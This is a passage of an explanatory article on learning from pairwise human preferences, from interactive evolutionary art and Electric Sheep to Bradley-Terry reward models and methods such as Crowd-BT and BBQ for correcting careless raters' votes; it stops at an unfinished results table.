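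The first experiment tested whether a good starting population saves money. Half the runs began with random images, and the other half began with images that a separate program had bred without human help, by searching for rare combinations of features such as symmetry and brightness. The new raters preferred the bred images to the random ones. After ten generations of human selection, the runs that started with bred images had improved significantly and had produced significantly better images than the runs with a random start. With so few generations, it seems wasteful to use them to get rid of plain grey images.

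The second experiment varied what the genes could express. In the original system, the genes describe a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its shade of grey. The network can contain wave functions, which make patterns repeat, and bell curves, which make them symmetrical. Lehman and Miikkulainen replaced these with a single S-shaped function. The original networks led to significantly better final images than the simplified ones. This suggests that a poor set of variations limits the result even when people do the selecting, because they can only choose among the variations the program offers.

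The third experiment used a deliberately dull task, arranging the same four pictures on a page. The pictures all started near the upper left corner, and each mutation shifted one of them by up to 50 units in each direction. Raters gave the final layouts significantly higher grades than the first ones. This is weaker evidence for human selection than the first two experiments, because random mutations alone would tend to spread the pictures out from the corner, and there were no runs with random selection for comparison.

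In Hall and Yaman's *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), five people graded 15 images from 1 to 10 in each of 25 generations, and each image's average grade was its fitness. A network trained on about 81,000 artworks generated the images, so even the random ones looked like art. Afterwards, 31 people who had not taken part compared ten of the best results with random images from the same network, and they preferred the evolved image 60% of the time. When the grades came from an automatic measure of beauty instead of people, they preferred the evolved image 49% of the time, no better than chance.

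Sixty per cent is a modest gain for 1,875 human grades, equivalent to a lead of about 0.4 in Bradley-Terry score. But Hall and Yaman's comparison with automatic grading is valuable because it shows that the improvement came from the people and not just from running an evolutionary algorithm for 25 generations.

### Open voting on a screensaver

In 1999, the programmer Scott Draves started Electric Sheep, a screensaver that shows abstract animations, called sheep, and uses its users' idle computers to draw new ones. His paper *The Interpretation of Dreams* explains how it worked in 2003. A string of 120 numbers described each sheep. Users could press the up arrow key to vote for the sheep on their screen, or the down arrow to vote against it. Popular sheep lived longer and were more likely to reproduce. The program made some new sheep by mutating and combining the genes of living ones, and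 others at random.

These votes are neither comparisons nor ratings. A user sees one sheep at a time and may respond or not, so the number of votes depends partly on how many people happen to be watching, and a screensaver runs mostly when nobody is using the computer. The sheep also had little time to collect votes. The server could hold only about thirty, and a new one arrived roughly every five minutes, so the average sheep must have stayed on the server for about two and a half hours. (DarwinTunes, a later web experiment that bred music, asked its listeners for ratings instead.)

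Draves wrote in 2003 that with more votes the algorithm "more quickly distills randomness into eye candy". But users could also design sheep by hand and add them to the population. *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (Draves, 2005) analysed 11 weeks of operation and concluded that the system worked less like an algorithm that optimises a fitness function and more like "an amplifier of its human collaborators' creativity".

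When people can contribute designs as well as votes, attractive results are poor evidence that the voting works, because a talented designer may have supplied the good genes. In Lehman and Miikkulainen's image-breeding runs, raters could only choose images, not contribute designs, so the improvement is easier to attribute to selection.

### A rating system inside the loop

In a tournament between two candidates, one mistaken vote can make a poor design a parent. A program can guard against this by comparing each design with many others and ranking the whole population before it selects. Krol and McCormack (2026) did this in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, using Glicko, a chess rating system, and a vision-language model as the judge instead of a person. The designs were abstract line drawings generated by an artist's software with 17 adjustable numbers. The artist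 has exhibited and sold work made with this software.

The model received two drawings and a written instruction, described each drawing in a sentence, gave a reason, and then chose one or declared a draw. Glicko turned the results into ratings, which the program used only to rank the 26 drawings in the population. The program used these ranks to pick parents by tournament. Each offspring's numbers were a weighted average of its parents' numbers, by default closer to those of the higher-ranked parent, and each number had a 10% chance of a further random change.

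Twenty-six drawings make 325 pairs. If the model judges them all, counting wins would give much the same order as Glicko, for the reasons in the previous section. Glicko is therefore mainly useful when the model judges only some of the pairs.

To test how well the model's output matched the artist's taste, Krol and McCormack had the artist make 1,500 comparisons among 100 drawings and used Glicko to turn the comparisons into a ranking. They then ranked the same drawings by several automatic methods, including formulas that measure image complexity and CLIP-IQA, which grades each image on its own by whether it fits the words "good design" better than "bad design".

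| Method | Spearman correlation with artist | Kendall's tau | Drawings shared in top 10 | Drawings shared in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compares all pairs | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 9 |
| Model compares all pairs without first giving reasons | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| CLIP-IQA grades | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1 | 9 |
| Best complexity formula | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0 | 2 |

Both correlations are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A Kendall's tau of 0.60 means the two rankings put about 80% of pairs in the same order. But the model and the artist had no drawings in common in their top five, and only one in their top ten. Two unrelated rankings of 100 drawings would also share one of their top ten on average, and four of their top twenty.

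This is probably because the 100 drawings included many messy ones. Krol and McCormack had mixed random drawings with selected ones, and a model that can only separate messy drawings from the rest will get most pairs right. That is useful early in a search, but once every drawing in the population is decent, the search depends on the distinctions the model failed to make. Some of the mismatch may also come from the artist's ranking, which is based on about 30 comparisons per drawing and so cannot be exact at the top.

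In the benchmark, comparisons had no real advantage over CLIP-IQA's grades and took far longer. Judging all 4,950 pairs took about 16 minutes on a fast graphics card, while CLIP-IQA graded the 100 drawings in less than a second. Judging a tenth of the pairs still gave a correlation of 0.75.

The artist nevertheless preferred the comparisons when breeding new drawings. Changing the words given to CLIP-IQA made little visible difference, but the written instructions to the vision-language model seemed to affect the direction of the search, which produced several drawings that the artist considered potentially useful. After several generations, though, the drawings often became too dark and dense, even with instructions to avoid this. Each generation descends from the winners of the last, so the effect of even a slight preference for dark drawings can build up. This is one artist's experience,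 and a control group might have been equally pleased with something else.

The artist also found the model too general, since it hadn't been trained on the artist's own choices. Takagi and Pallez cite several earlier systems that instead trained a model on the user's past evaluations and used it to do some of the grading. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies the idea to problems with several conflicting goals, such as low cost and high strength. The program first searches without help for a range of good compromises. It then has the user compare a few pairs, fits a preference model to the answers, and uses that model to select which candidates survive and which become parents. It chooses later questions to be as informative as possible. It also keeps a separate archive of solutions from the whole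 range, because the population soon crowds into the region that the current model rates highest.

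## How a reward model is fitted to human comparisons

A Bradley-Terry table holds scores only for items that raters have voted on, so it is of little use for training a language model, which rarely writes the same long response twice. A reward model replaces the score *s*ᵢ of item *i* with a function *r*(*x*, *y*), which returns a score for any prompt *x* and response *y*. It can therefore score responses that no one has compared, just as a preference model fitted to a user's answers can score designs that the user has never compared.

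Statisticians took this step long before language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces it to 1973, when Springall made an item's score a weighted sum of measured features. With such a model, a sports analyst can rate a new team from its players or budget before its first match.

### Scoring designs nobody has compared

Koyama and Igarashi (2018), in *Computational Design with Crowds*, describe a system that does this for designs controlled by sliders. A photo editor, for example, might have six sliders for brightness, contrast, saturation and the balance of red, green and blue. The system estimates how good every possible setting looks:

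1. The program picks slider settings at random and makes a design from each.
2. Crowd workers see two designs at a time and say which is better, and how clearly, on a five-point scale.
3. The program calculates a goodness value for each design. It looks for values that agree with the answers as far as possible and that also vary smoothly from one setting to the next.
4. It fits a smooth surface through these values, which gives a goodness value for every setting, including those no one has seen.

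The program can then search the surface by generating 2,000 random settings, looking up the goodness of each and showing the user the best nine. The photo version used 200 tasks of ten comparisons each, at 2 cents per task, so the crowd's answers cost $4. A face model with 53 sliders took 600 tasks, which cost $12.

Step 4 works only if similar settings look similarly good. This assumption is reasonable for brightness, but changing one word in a written answer can make a correct statement false, so a reward model has to learn which responses count as similar. Mistakes in the surface do limited harm in Koyama and Igarashi's system because the user looks at the suggestions and makes the final choice, but nobody checks each response when a policy trains against a reward model.

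### The loss and one training pair

As Liu and colleagues describe it, a reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. The 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA produces 4,096 of them. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the score.

The Bradley-Terry formula then works as before. Write *y*⁺ for the response the rater preferred, *y*⁻ for the one the rater rejected, and σ for the logistic function. The loss for one comparison is

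loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other, and rises to 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Minimising the total loss over all comparisons is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of a Bradley-Terry table, except that training adjusts the network's weights instead of a separate score for each item.

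A small increase in the preferred response's score reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred score minus the rejected one. A small increase in the rejected response's score raises the loss at the same rate. For the weights in the final layer, one training step is therefore

change in weights = learning rate × (1 − σ(gap)) × (features of *y*⁺ − features of *y*⁻)

For the question about the president of South Africa, the rater preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the bare "Jacob Zuma". This simplified example uses only two features, one that equals 1 for a correct answer and one that equals 1 for a long answer. Both features equal 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. The current weights are 0.5 for correctness and −1 for length.

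1. The preferred response scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the rejected one scores 0, so the gap is −0.5.
2. σ(−0.5) is 0.38. The model gave the rater's choice a 38% chance, and the loss is 0.97.
3. The step is proportional to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.062, to 0.562 and −0.938.
4. The preferred response now scores −0.376, and its predicted chance of winning rises to 41%.

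Elo's update has the same form, but it changes only the ratings of the two players, while this step changes weights that apply to every response. Every other long answer also gained 0.062, including the wrong ones. The comparison can't show whether the rater cared about correctness or length, so training rewards both. It takes other comparisons to separate them, such as one in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. (Real features have no such labels, and training usually adjusts the layers that compute them too.)

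### One comparison per response

When Sun and colleagues did their analysis, Chatbot Arena had about 1.7 million pairwise votes on 130 language models, so each model had appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical data set for a reward model, each response appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses provide *N*/2 comparisons.

Separate scores for each response would be meaningless with so few votes. Every preferred response has won its only comparison, so the best fit would put it infinitely far above its opponent, and nothing would connect one pair to another. The shared weights solve both problems because a response's score depends on votes about other responses with similar features. Sun and colleagues proved that the learned score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true score varies smoothly with the features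 and the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A 70% chance of winning is easier to interpret for two chess players, who can play again and get a different result, than for two responses that are compared only once. Sun and colleagues imagine drawing a rater at random. Each response has a true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A 70% chance then means that 70% of raters would choose the first response, whether they see it as slightly better or have quite different tastes.

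### Score levels between prompts

The overall level of the scores in a Bradley-Terry table is arbitrary. In a reward model, the level is arbitrary for each prompt separately, because raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model gives two poems written for the same prompt scores of 5 and 4, and two answers to a factual question scores of 1 and −1. If we added 10 to both poems' scores, or subtracted 10, the model would still predict every vote equally well. We therefore can't conclude from the scores that the worse poem is a better response than the better factual answer.

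Training subtracts one response's list of features from the other's. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out. The network still produces some overall level of scores for each prompt, but the comparisons don't determine it.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to reject all responses below a fixed score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes labeling some responses as good, normal or bad. Its reward model spreads probability over a fixed scale of ratings instead of giving a single score, and the labels are used to train it on which part of the scale to use. Adding the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one percentage point in either direction for all four model sizes, probably because the benchmarks mostly test which response is better. A model can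 get this right even if its ratings don't show whether either response is good.

The missing level does less harm in policy training. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt adds the same amount to every policy's average, so the best policy stays the same. Some training methods remove the level altogether. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the policy write several responses to each prompt and uses

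(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

as Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, explain. Any constant for the prompt cancels in the subtraction.

Raters could also compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated raters and got better reward models than with same-prompt comparisons, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. But the simulated ratings came from a reward model whose scores for responses to different prompts may not have been comparable. It is also unclear how consistently people could judge whether a poem is better than an answer about South Africa.

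### What training recovers when the model is wrong

So far, the votes have followed the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the data, without assuming that responses have true scores. Let P(*x*, *y*, *y*′) be the probability that a comparison picked at random from the data source has prompt *x*, preferred response *y* and rejected response *y*′. The data then imply a preference probability for each pair:

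ω(*y* beats *y*′) = P(*x*, *y*, *y*′) / (P(*x*, *y*, *y*′) + P(*x*, *y*′, *y*))

This is just the share of comparisons between the two that *y* wins. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce all these probabilities exactly when each response has a positive number *h*(*x*, *y*) such that

P(*x*, *y*, *y*′) / P(*x*, *y*′, *y*) = *h*(*x*, *y*) / *h*(*x*, *y*′)

The left side is the odds that *y* beats *y*′, and the numbers *h* are the strengths from the ordinary Bradley-Terry table. The condition therefore requires odds to multiply along a chain, as they did for the three drawings.

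Pukdee and colleagues also proved that the condition holds whenever the data source draws the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt. A developer could arrange this by having one program write good responses and another write bad ones. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of how many times as often it appears among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones. If it appears three times as often, its score is log 3, about 1.1.

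Independence between the preferred and rejected responses guarantees a good fit, but a good fit is possible without it. When a rater compares two responses from the same language model, whether one wins depends on the other, so the preferred and rejected responses are generally not independent, even if the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues are more worried about data in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related and the Bradley-Terry model may fit badly.

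Their second theorem describes what happens in that case. Suppose the data give *y* a probability *p* of winning and the model predicts *q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch, is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The mismatch is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as they move apart. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, apart from terms that training can't change, the expected loss is proportional to the average mismatch, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry fit that the network can express. If that fit is still wrong for some pairs, it will be most accurate on the pairs that raters compared most.

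To check this, they added circular preferences to artificial data in a way that left each response's expected wins, and therefore the closest Bradley-Terry scores, unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win rates fell only from 10 to 7 percentage points, because no set of scores could reproduce the circular preferences.

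The choice of pairs can even change which response scores highest. Suppose response C is a copy of B with an obvious spelling mistake, and A answers the same prompt in a different style. Raters who see B next to C notice the mistake, and 90% choose B. Style matters more when they compare either one with A, so 55% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. Both fits below set C's score to 0.

| | True rate | Fit with all pairs equally common | Fit with A–B ten times as common |
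|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 43% | 53% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% | 76% |
| Score of A | – | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| Score of B | – | 1.25 | 1.03 |

If each pair is compared equally often, B scores highest because it easily beats its own misspelt copy, even though most raters prefer A to both B and the copy. If A and B are compared more often, A scores highest, although the raters' preferences are the same. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change either result. A developer who adds many edited pairs to a data set may therefore change the ranking of responses that nobody edited.

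### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has to put responses in the right order but doesn't have to predict win rates accurately. In best-of-*N* sampling, a common use of reward models, the language model writes *N* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling or cubing all the scores wouldn't change which response is kept. Tournament selection in an evolutionary search also depends only on the order of the scores.

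If only the order of the responses matters, developers can use simpler methods than Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues labelled each response as a winner or a loser, trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from that response alone, and used its output as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and simulated raters who made mistakes in 5% to 38% of comparisons. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses. The classifier generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the comparisons were wrong.

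These results support using the classifier for noisy data, but best-of-*N* sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the test couldn't show whether the gaps between scores are useful for other purposes. Like ranking by win rate, the classifier also ignores the strength of each response's opponent. This should matter less when the opponents are random responses from the same language model.

Choi and colleagues tested the argument in policy training. Their method replaces GRPO's values with evenly spaced ones, from 2 for the best response in a group to −2 for the worst. In one experiment on writing summaries, a policy trained on ranks for 100 steps matched the average score of GRPO's final policy on new prompts. A language model judge picked the rank-trained policy's summaries 52% of the time, so the two policies barely differed in quality, but the rank-trained one got there earlier in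 training. Ranks may owe some of this speed to larger training steps, which they tend to produce according to the researchers' analysis.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If three responses score 5, 4.9 and 1, GRPO gives them values of about 0.73, 0.68 and −1.41, while ranks give them 2, 0 and −2. GRPO's almost equal treatment of the first two seems better if the scores are accurate, and worse if the gaps between scores are mostly noise.

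Gaps matter in the usual RLHF objective because the policy has to balance higher scores against the penalty for drifting from the original model. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect as halving the penalty. Gaps matter again when an improvement on one prompt makes the responses to another worse. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example with three prompts and three strategies for answering them. The quality values here are one choice that fits it:

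| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total quality | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

If the policy can't tell the prompts apart, it must use one strategy for all of them. C is the best choice, but A wins the most comparisons, even with perfect raters. Zhao and colleagues proved that cases like this exist for every method that learns only from such comparisons, and that the worst-case loss grows with the number of strategies. They suggest that this problem affects reasoning in which a model checks and corrects its own work. Such checking may look clumsy next to a direct answer on most questions but prevent serious errors on a few. A policy that can recognise those few hard questions would avoid much of the problem.

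The gaps that Bradley-Terry learns may be wrong for such trade-offs, because they measure how reliably raters choose one response over another, which can be very different from how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs have win rates close to 100%, so the model gives them similarly large gaps.

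Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The raters reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the comparisons. This test favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted, and the raters didn't actually have to pay. But the extra question adds little time and directly collects information that a vote leaves out.

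## Errors by careless and inconsistent raters

A plain Bradley-Terry fit and an ordinary reward model both treat every vote as equally trustworthy. Votes go wrong in at least three ways, and the remedies differ. Careful raters sometimes misread a response or click the wrong button. Some raters make far more errors than others, because they don't know the subject or because they answer at random to collect the pay. Other errors lean in one direction, as when raters favour whichever option they see first. (Careful raters may also disagree because they want different things, which isn't an error at all.)

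### Random slips

Suppose attentive raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time, but every vote has a 20% chance of coming out reversed. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded votes, and the score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. In general, a flip rate of *ε* turns a true win rate *p* into

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*

If *ε* is below a half, A's chance of winning a recorded vote is above 50% whenever *p* is, so A stays ahead of B. When every pair meets equally often, the flips also leave the order of the expected win totals unchanged. The whole ranking therefore stays the same, but finding it takes more votes. For close pairs, a 20% flip rate requires about 1/(1 − 2*ε)² = 2.8 times as many. This is also why the simulated T-shirt search by Isoda and colleagues could reach its usual quality with only 70% of votes accurate, after a slower start.

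Large gaps shrink more than small ones, though, because no item can now win more than 80% of its votes. This can change the order of items that are compared only indirectly. Suppose raters compare only X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with W, and the true scores are 0 for Z, 1.2 for Y, 2.4 for X and 2.6 for W. With unlimited votes and 20% of them flipped, X scores 1.34 and W only 1.14, because X's lead over Z consists of two small gaps, which shrink less than W's single large one.

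If we know the flip rate, we can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimisation, and the same algebra works for the loss of a reward model:

corrected loss = ((1 − *ε*) × loss for the recorded vote − *ε* × loss for the reversed vote) / (1 − 2*ε*)

With *ε* = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the first loss minus 0.33 times the second. A wrong vote swaps the two losses, and averaging over right and wrong votes gives exactly the loss for the correct vote. At *ε* = 0.5, the votes contain no information and the formula divides by zero. According to the guide, most real noise is between 5% and 20%, but that is a wide range, and a single rate for everyone ignores the differences between raters.

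### Giving each rater a reliability

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the Bradley-Terry model to estimate those differences from the votes. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives rater *k* a reliability *η*ₖ, the probability that the rater's vote agrees with the true preference:

P(*k* prefers *i* to *j*) = *η*ₖ σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + (1 − *η*ₖ) σ(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)

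σ is the logistic function, as before. A rater with a reliability of 1 follows the ordinary model. At 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every pair, so that rater's votes have no effect on the scores. Someone who has misread the instructions and picks the worse item every time has a reliability near 0, and the method counts their votes in reverse.

Suppose A leads B by 3 points and a rater votes for B. The ordinary model gives this vote a 4.7% chance, and the vote pulls the two scores together with a strength of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. If the rater has a reliability of 0.9, the calculation changes:

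1. The vote now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.138.
2. Its pull is (2*η* − 1) × σ(3) × σ(−3) / 0.138, which is 0.8 × 0.045 / 0.138, or about 0.26.

The vote is more likely to be a mistake than a genuine preference, so it loses nearly three quarters of its effect on the scores. The effect of a vote between two items with equal scores falls much less, from 0.5 to 0.4.

Crowd-BT first fits the scores as if every rater were perfect. It then adjusts each rater's reliability, *η*, to fit their votes, refits the scores, and repeats. If we reverse the sign of every score and replace every *η* with 1 − *η*, all the probabilities stay the same, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether a crowd is good or gets everything backwards. Starting from perfect raters assumes that the crowd is good. We can instead set the starting values from a few gold pairs, whose right answer is already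 known.

Chen and colleagues simulated both versions with 100 items, 100 raters and 4,000 votes. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average reliability | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, all raters start as perfect | Crowd-BT, start from 5 gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
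| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

The row for 0.50 is striking because the votes as a whole are little better than coin flips. Individual raters still differ, and Crowd-BT uses both those who are mostly right and those who are mostly wrong. Its result without gold pairs may have been luck, since the ordinary fit it starts from was slightly better than chance. If the sample had leaned slightly the other way, the ranking would probably have been upside down, as in the last two rows.

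The gain was smaller with real people. On a crowdsourcing site, 624 raters made 12,728 comparisons of which of two passages was harder to read. Experts had already assigned the 491 passages to reading levels. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order and Bradley-Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting gave only 66.9%, presumably because it treats a 3-to-2 result like a unanimous one. About half of the raters came out as perfect, so Crowd-BT had few errors to correct.

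Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, repeated the test on a slightly smaller version of the reading data and found a similar gain, from 68.0% to 70.0%. They also used about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older, on which Crowd-BT scored 79.17% and Bradley-Terry 79.01%. The organisers had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age differences, so this simple screening may already have given most of the benefit of estimating reliability. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters, Bradley-Terry got much worse, while the methods that estimate reliability worsened far less.

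Their own method uses reliability differently, as a multiplier on the score gap:

P(*k* prefers *i* to *j*) = σ(*β*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

A rater with *β* = 0.5 picks the better item 82% of the time when the gap is 3 and 95% of the time when it is 6. This describes someone with limited expertise who still gets obvious cases right, whereas Crowd-BT describes a careless rater who makes some mistakes however obvious the answer is. The two methods were within half a percentage point of each other on both data sets, so choosing between them seems to matter much less than estimating rater reliability at all.

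### Judgements and coin flips

BBQ, short for Bayesian Bradley-Terry with rater quality, assumes that a rater either judges or guesses. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give rater *r* a quality *q*ᵣ between 0 and 1:

P(*r* prefers *i* to *j*) = *q*ᵣ σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + (1 − *q*ᵣ)/2

In BBQ, a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability *q*ᵣ and otherwise flips a coin. Setting *q* = 2*η* − 1 gives Crowd-BT's formula, except that *η* can't fall below 0.5. BBQ can therefore ignore a rater who is always wrong but can't reverse their votes. The limit on *η* also removes the upside-down solution. This seems a good tradeoff for ordinary crowds, where people who guess are probably more common than people who are reliably wrong.

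The method is Bayesian in that it begins with a prior, a rough expectation of what strengths and qualities are plausible, which keeps a handful of votes from producing extreme estimates. Then it repeats three steps:

1. For each vote, calculate the probability that it was a judgement and not a coin flip. If *q* is 0.8 and A leads B by 3 points, this is 88% for a vote for A and 28% for a vote for B.
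2. Set each rater's quality to the average of these probabilities over their votes, adjusted towards the prior.
3. Update the items' strengths with Zermelo's rule, again adjusted towards the prior. Each vote counts as a fraction of a vote, so the vote for B counts as 0.28.

Multiplying 0.28 by the ordinary pull of 0.95 gives about 0.26, the same as in Crowd-BT with a reliability of 0.9. The advantage is computational, since no round can worsen the overall fit to the votes and the prior, and the procedure needs no step size. But it is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes bring no improvement. Such a point would be the best solution in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, though it may not be here.

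Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on votes about chatbots and compressed images. Most of these data sets have no true ranking, so the researchers drew new samples from the recorded votes and checked how often the same item ranked first.

| Votes | Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, screened raters | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Images, unscreened raters | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
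| Images, both groups | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| Chatbots (HUMAINE) | 97.3% | 85.6% | 97.5% |

This measures stability rather than accuracy, since a method that always put the same wrong item first would score 100%. The image test provides one check of accuracy because it included the original picture, which ought to look better than its compressed versions. BBQ was the only method to rank the original first using the unscreened raters alone. BBQ's improvement was mainly at the top of the ranking. For the whole ranking, Kendall's tau never differed by more than about 0.02 between BBQ and the Bayesian fit without rater quality.

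Screening the raters made all three methods work well, so BBQ is most useful when screening is too expensive or has failed. BBQ also needs many raters, and several votes from each, to tell the raters apart.

### How much do wrong labels hurt a reward model?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in part of a public set of 160,800 comparisons, trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61%, and it fell to chance only when half were swapped.

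The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and for the larger one, when 33% were. The flip-rate formula similarly predicts that gaps halve at a flip rate of 19% when the true preference is 90%, and at about 25% for close pairs. In policy training, smaller gaps weaken the scores relative to the penalty.

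Swapping 30% of the training labels changed the order noticeably. The resulting model disagreed with the clean model on 20% of test pairs. Much of this disagreement doesn't show up in accuracy because the test labels are noisy too. According to Wu, the researchers who built the data set agreed with its raters only 63% of the time, so a change for the worse often counts as an improvement.

The swaps also raised the correlation between a response's score and its length, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random errors had weakened the evidence about quality, and the model relied more on length, which is easy to detect. This problem is specific to reward models, because a table of scores for fixed items doesn't use the items' features.

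Wu also found that swapping only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This matters because raters probably err most often on close pairs. The result is surprising, since votes against a large gap should change the scores most, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

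Reward models also tolerated a good deal of random error in other experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary, and 53.2% when all of them were. Some arbitrary labels are right by chance, so making half the labels arbitrary is milder than reversing half of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer, and found the same overall trend as without noise. Its theory predicts that the trend needs more comparisons to appear with noise, because the errors first have to average out.

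### Knowing whom to trust

Estimating reliability doesn't require several votes on the same pair. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, Crowd-BT did best when each of 4,000 votes was on a separately drawn pair, getting 94% to 96% of the ranking correct. It got 79% to 81% when the votes covered 200 pairs, with 20 votes on each. But there were only 100 items, so each appeared in about 80 votes, and Crowd-BT could check a rater's choices against other raters' votes on the same items.

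Reward models usually get only one comparison per response, so a vote can be checked only against the reward model's own prediction. This could work in principle, but it requires a record of who cast each vote and many votes from each person. If someone agrees with the predictions 80% of the time in the long run, their agreement rate typically varies by about 6 percentage points over 40 votes and about 18 over 5 votes. Shejole and colleagues simulated 25,000 votes and raised the number of raters from 500 to 8,000, which left each with about three votes. Every method performed worse, and Crowd-BT declined more than their own method.

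A more direct approach is to mix in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies this with a model of raters much like BBQ's, in which a person is either fully committed or answering at random. Such questions cost money, and they measure reliability only on pairs where someone can supply a right answer.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested reliability estimates in the training of language models. They used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters with about four votes on each pair. Their method works as follows:

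1. For each rater, the program estimates how often they vote for the first response, the second or a tie, given each possible true answer. This captures habits such as calling everything a tie.
2. It combines the votes into a most probable true answer for each comparison, re-estimates the raters' habits from these answers, and repeats.
3. It drops comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie.
4. It gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree. Before a final rescaling, the weight is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.19 for a 3-to-1 vote among equally reliable raters, and 0 for an even split.

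The researchers then trained policies on the weighted comparisons directly, without a reward model. Two benchmarks counted how often the policy's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
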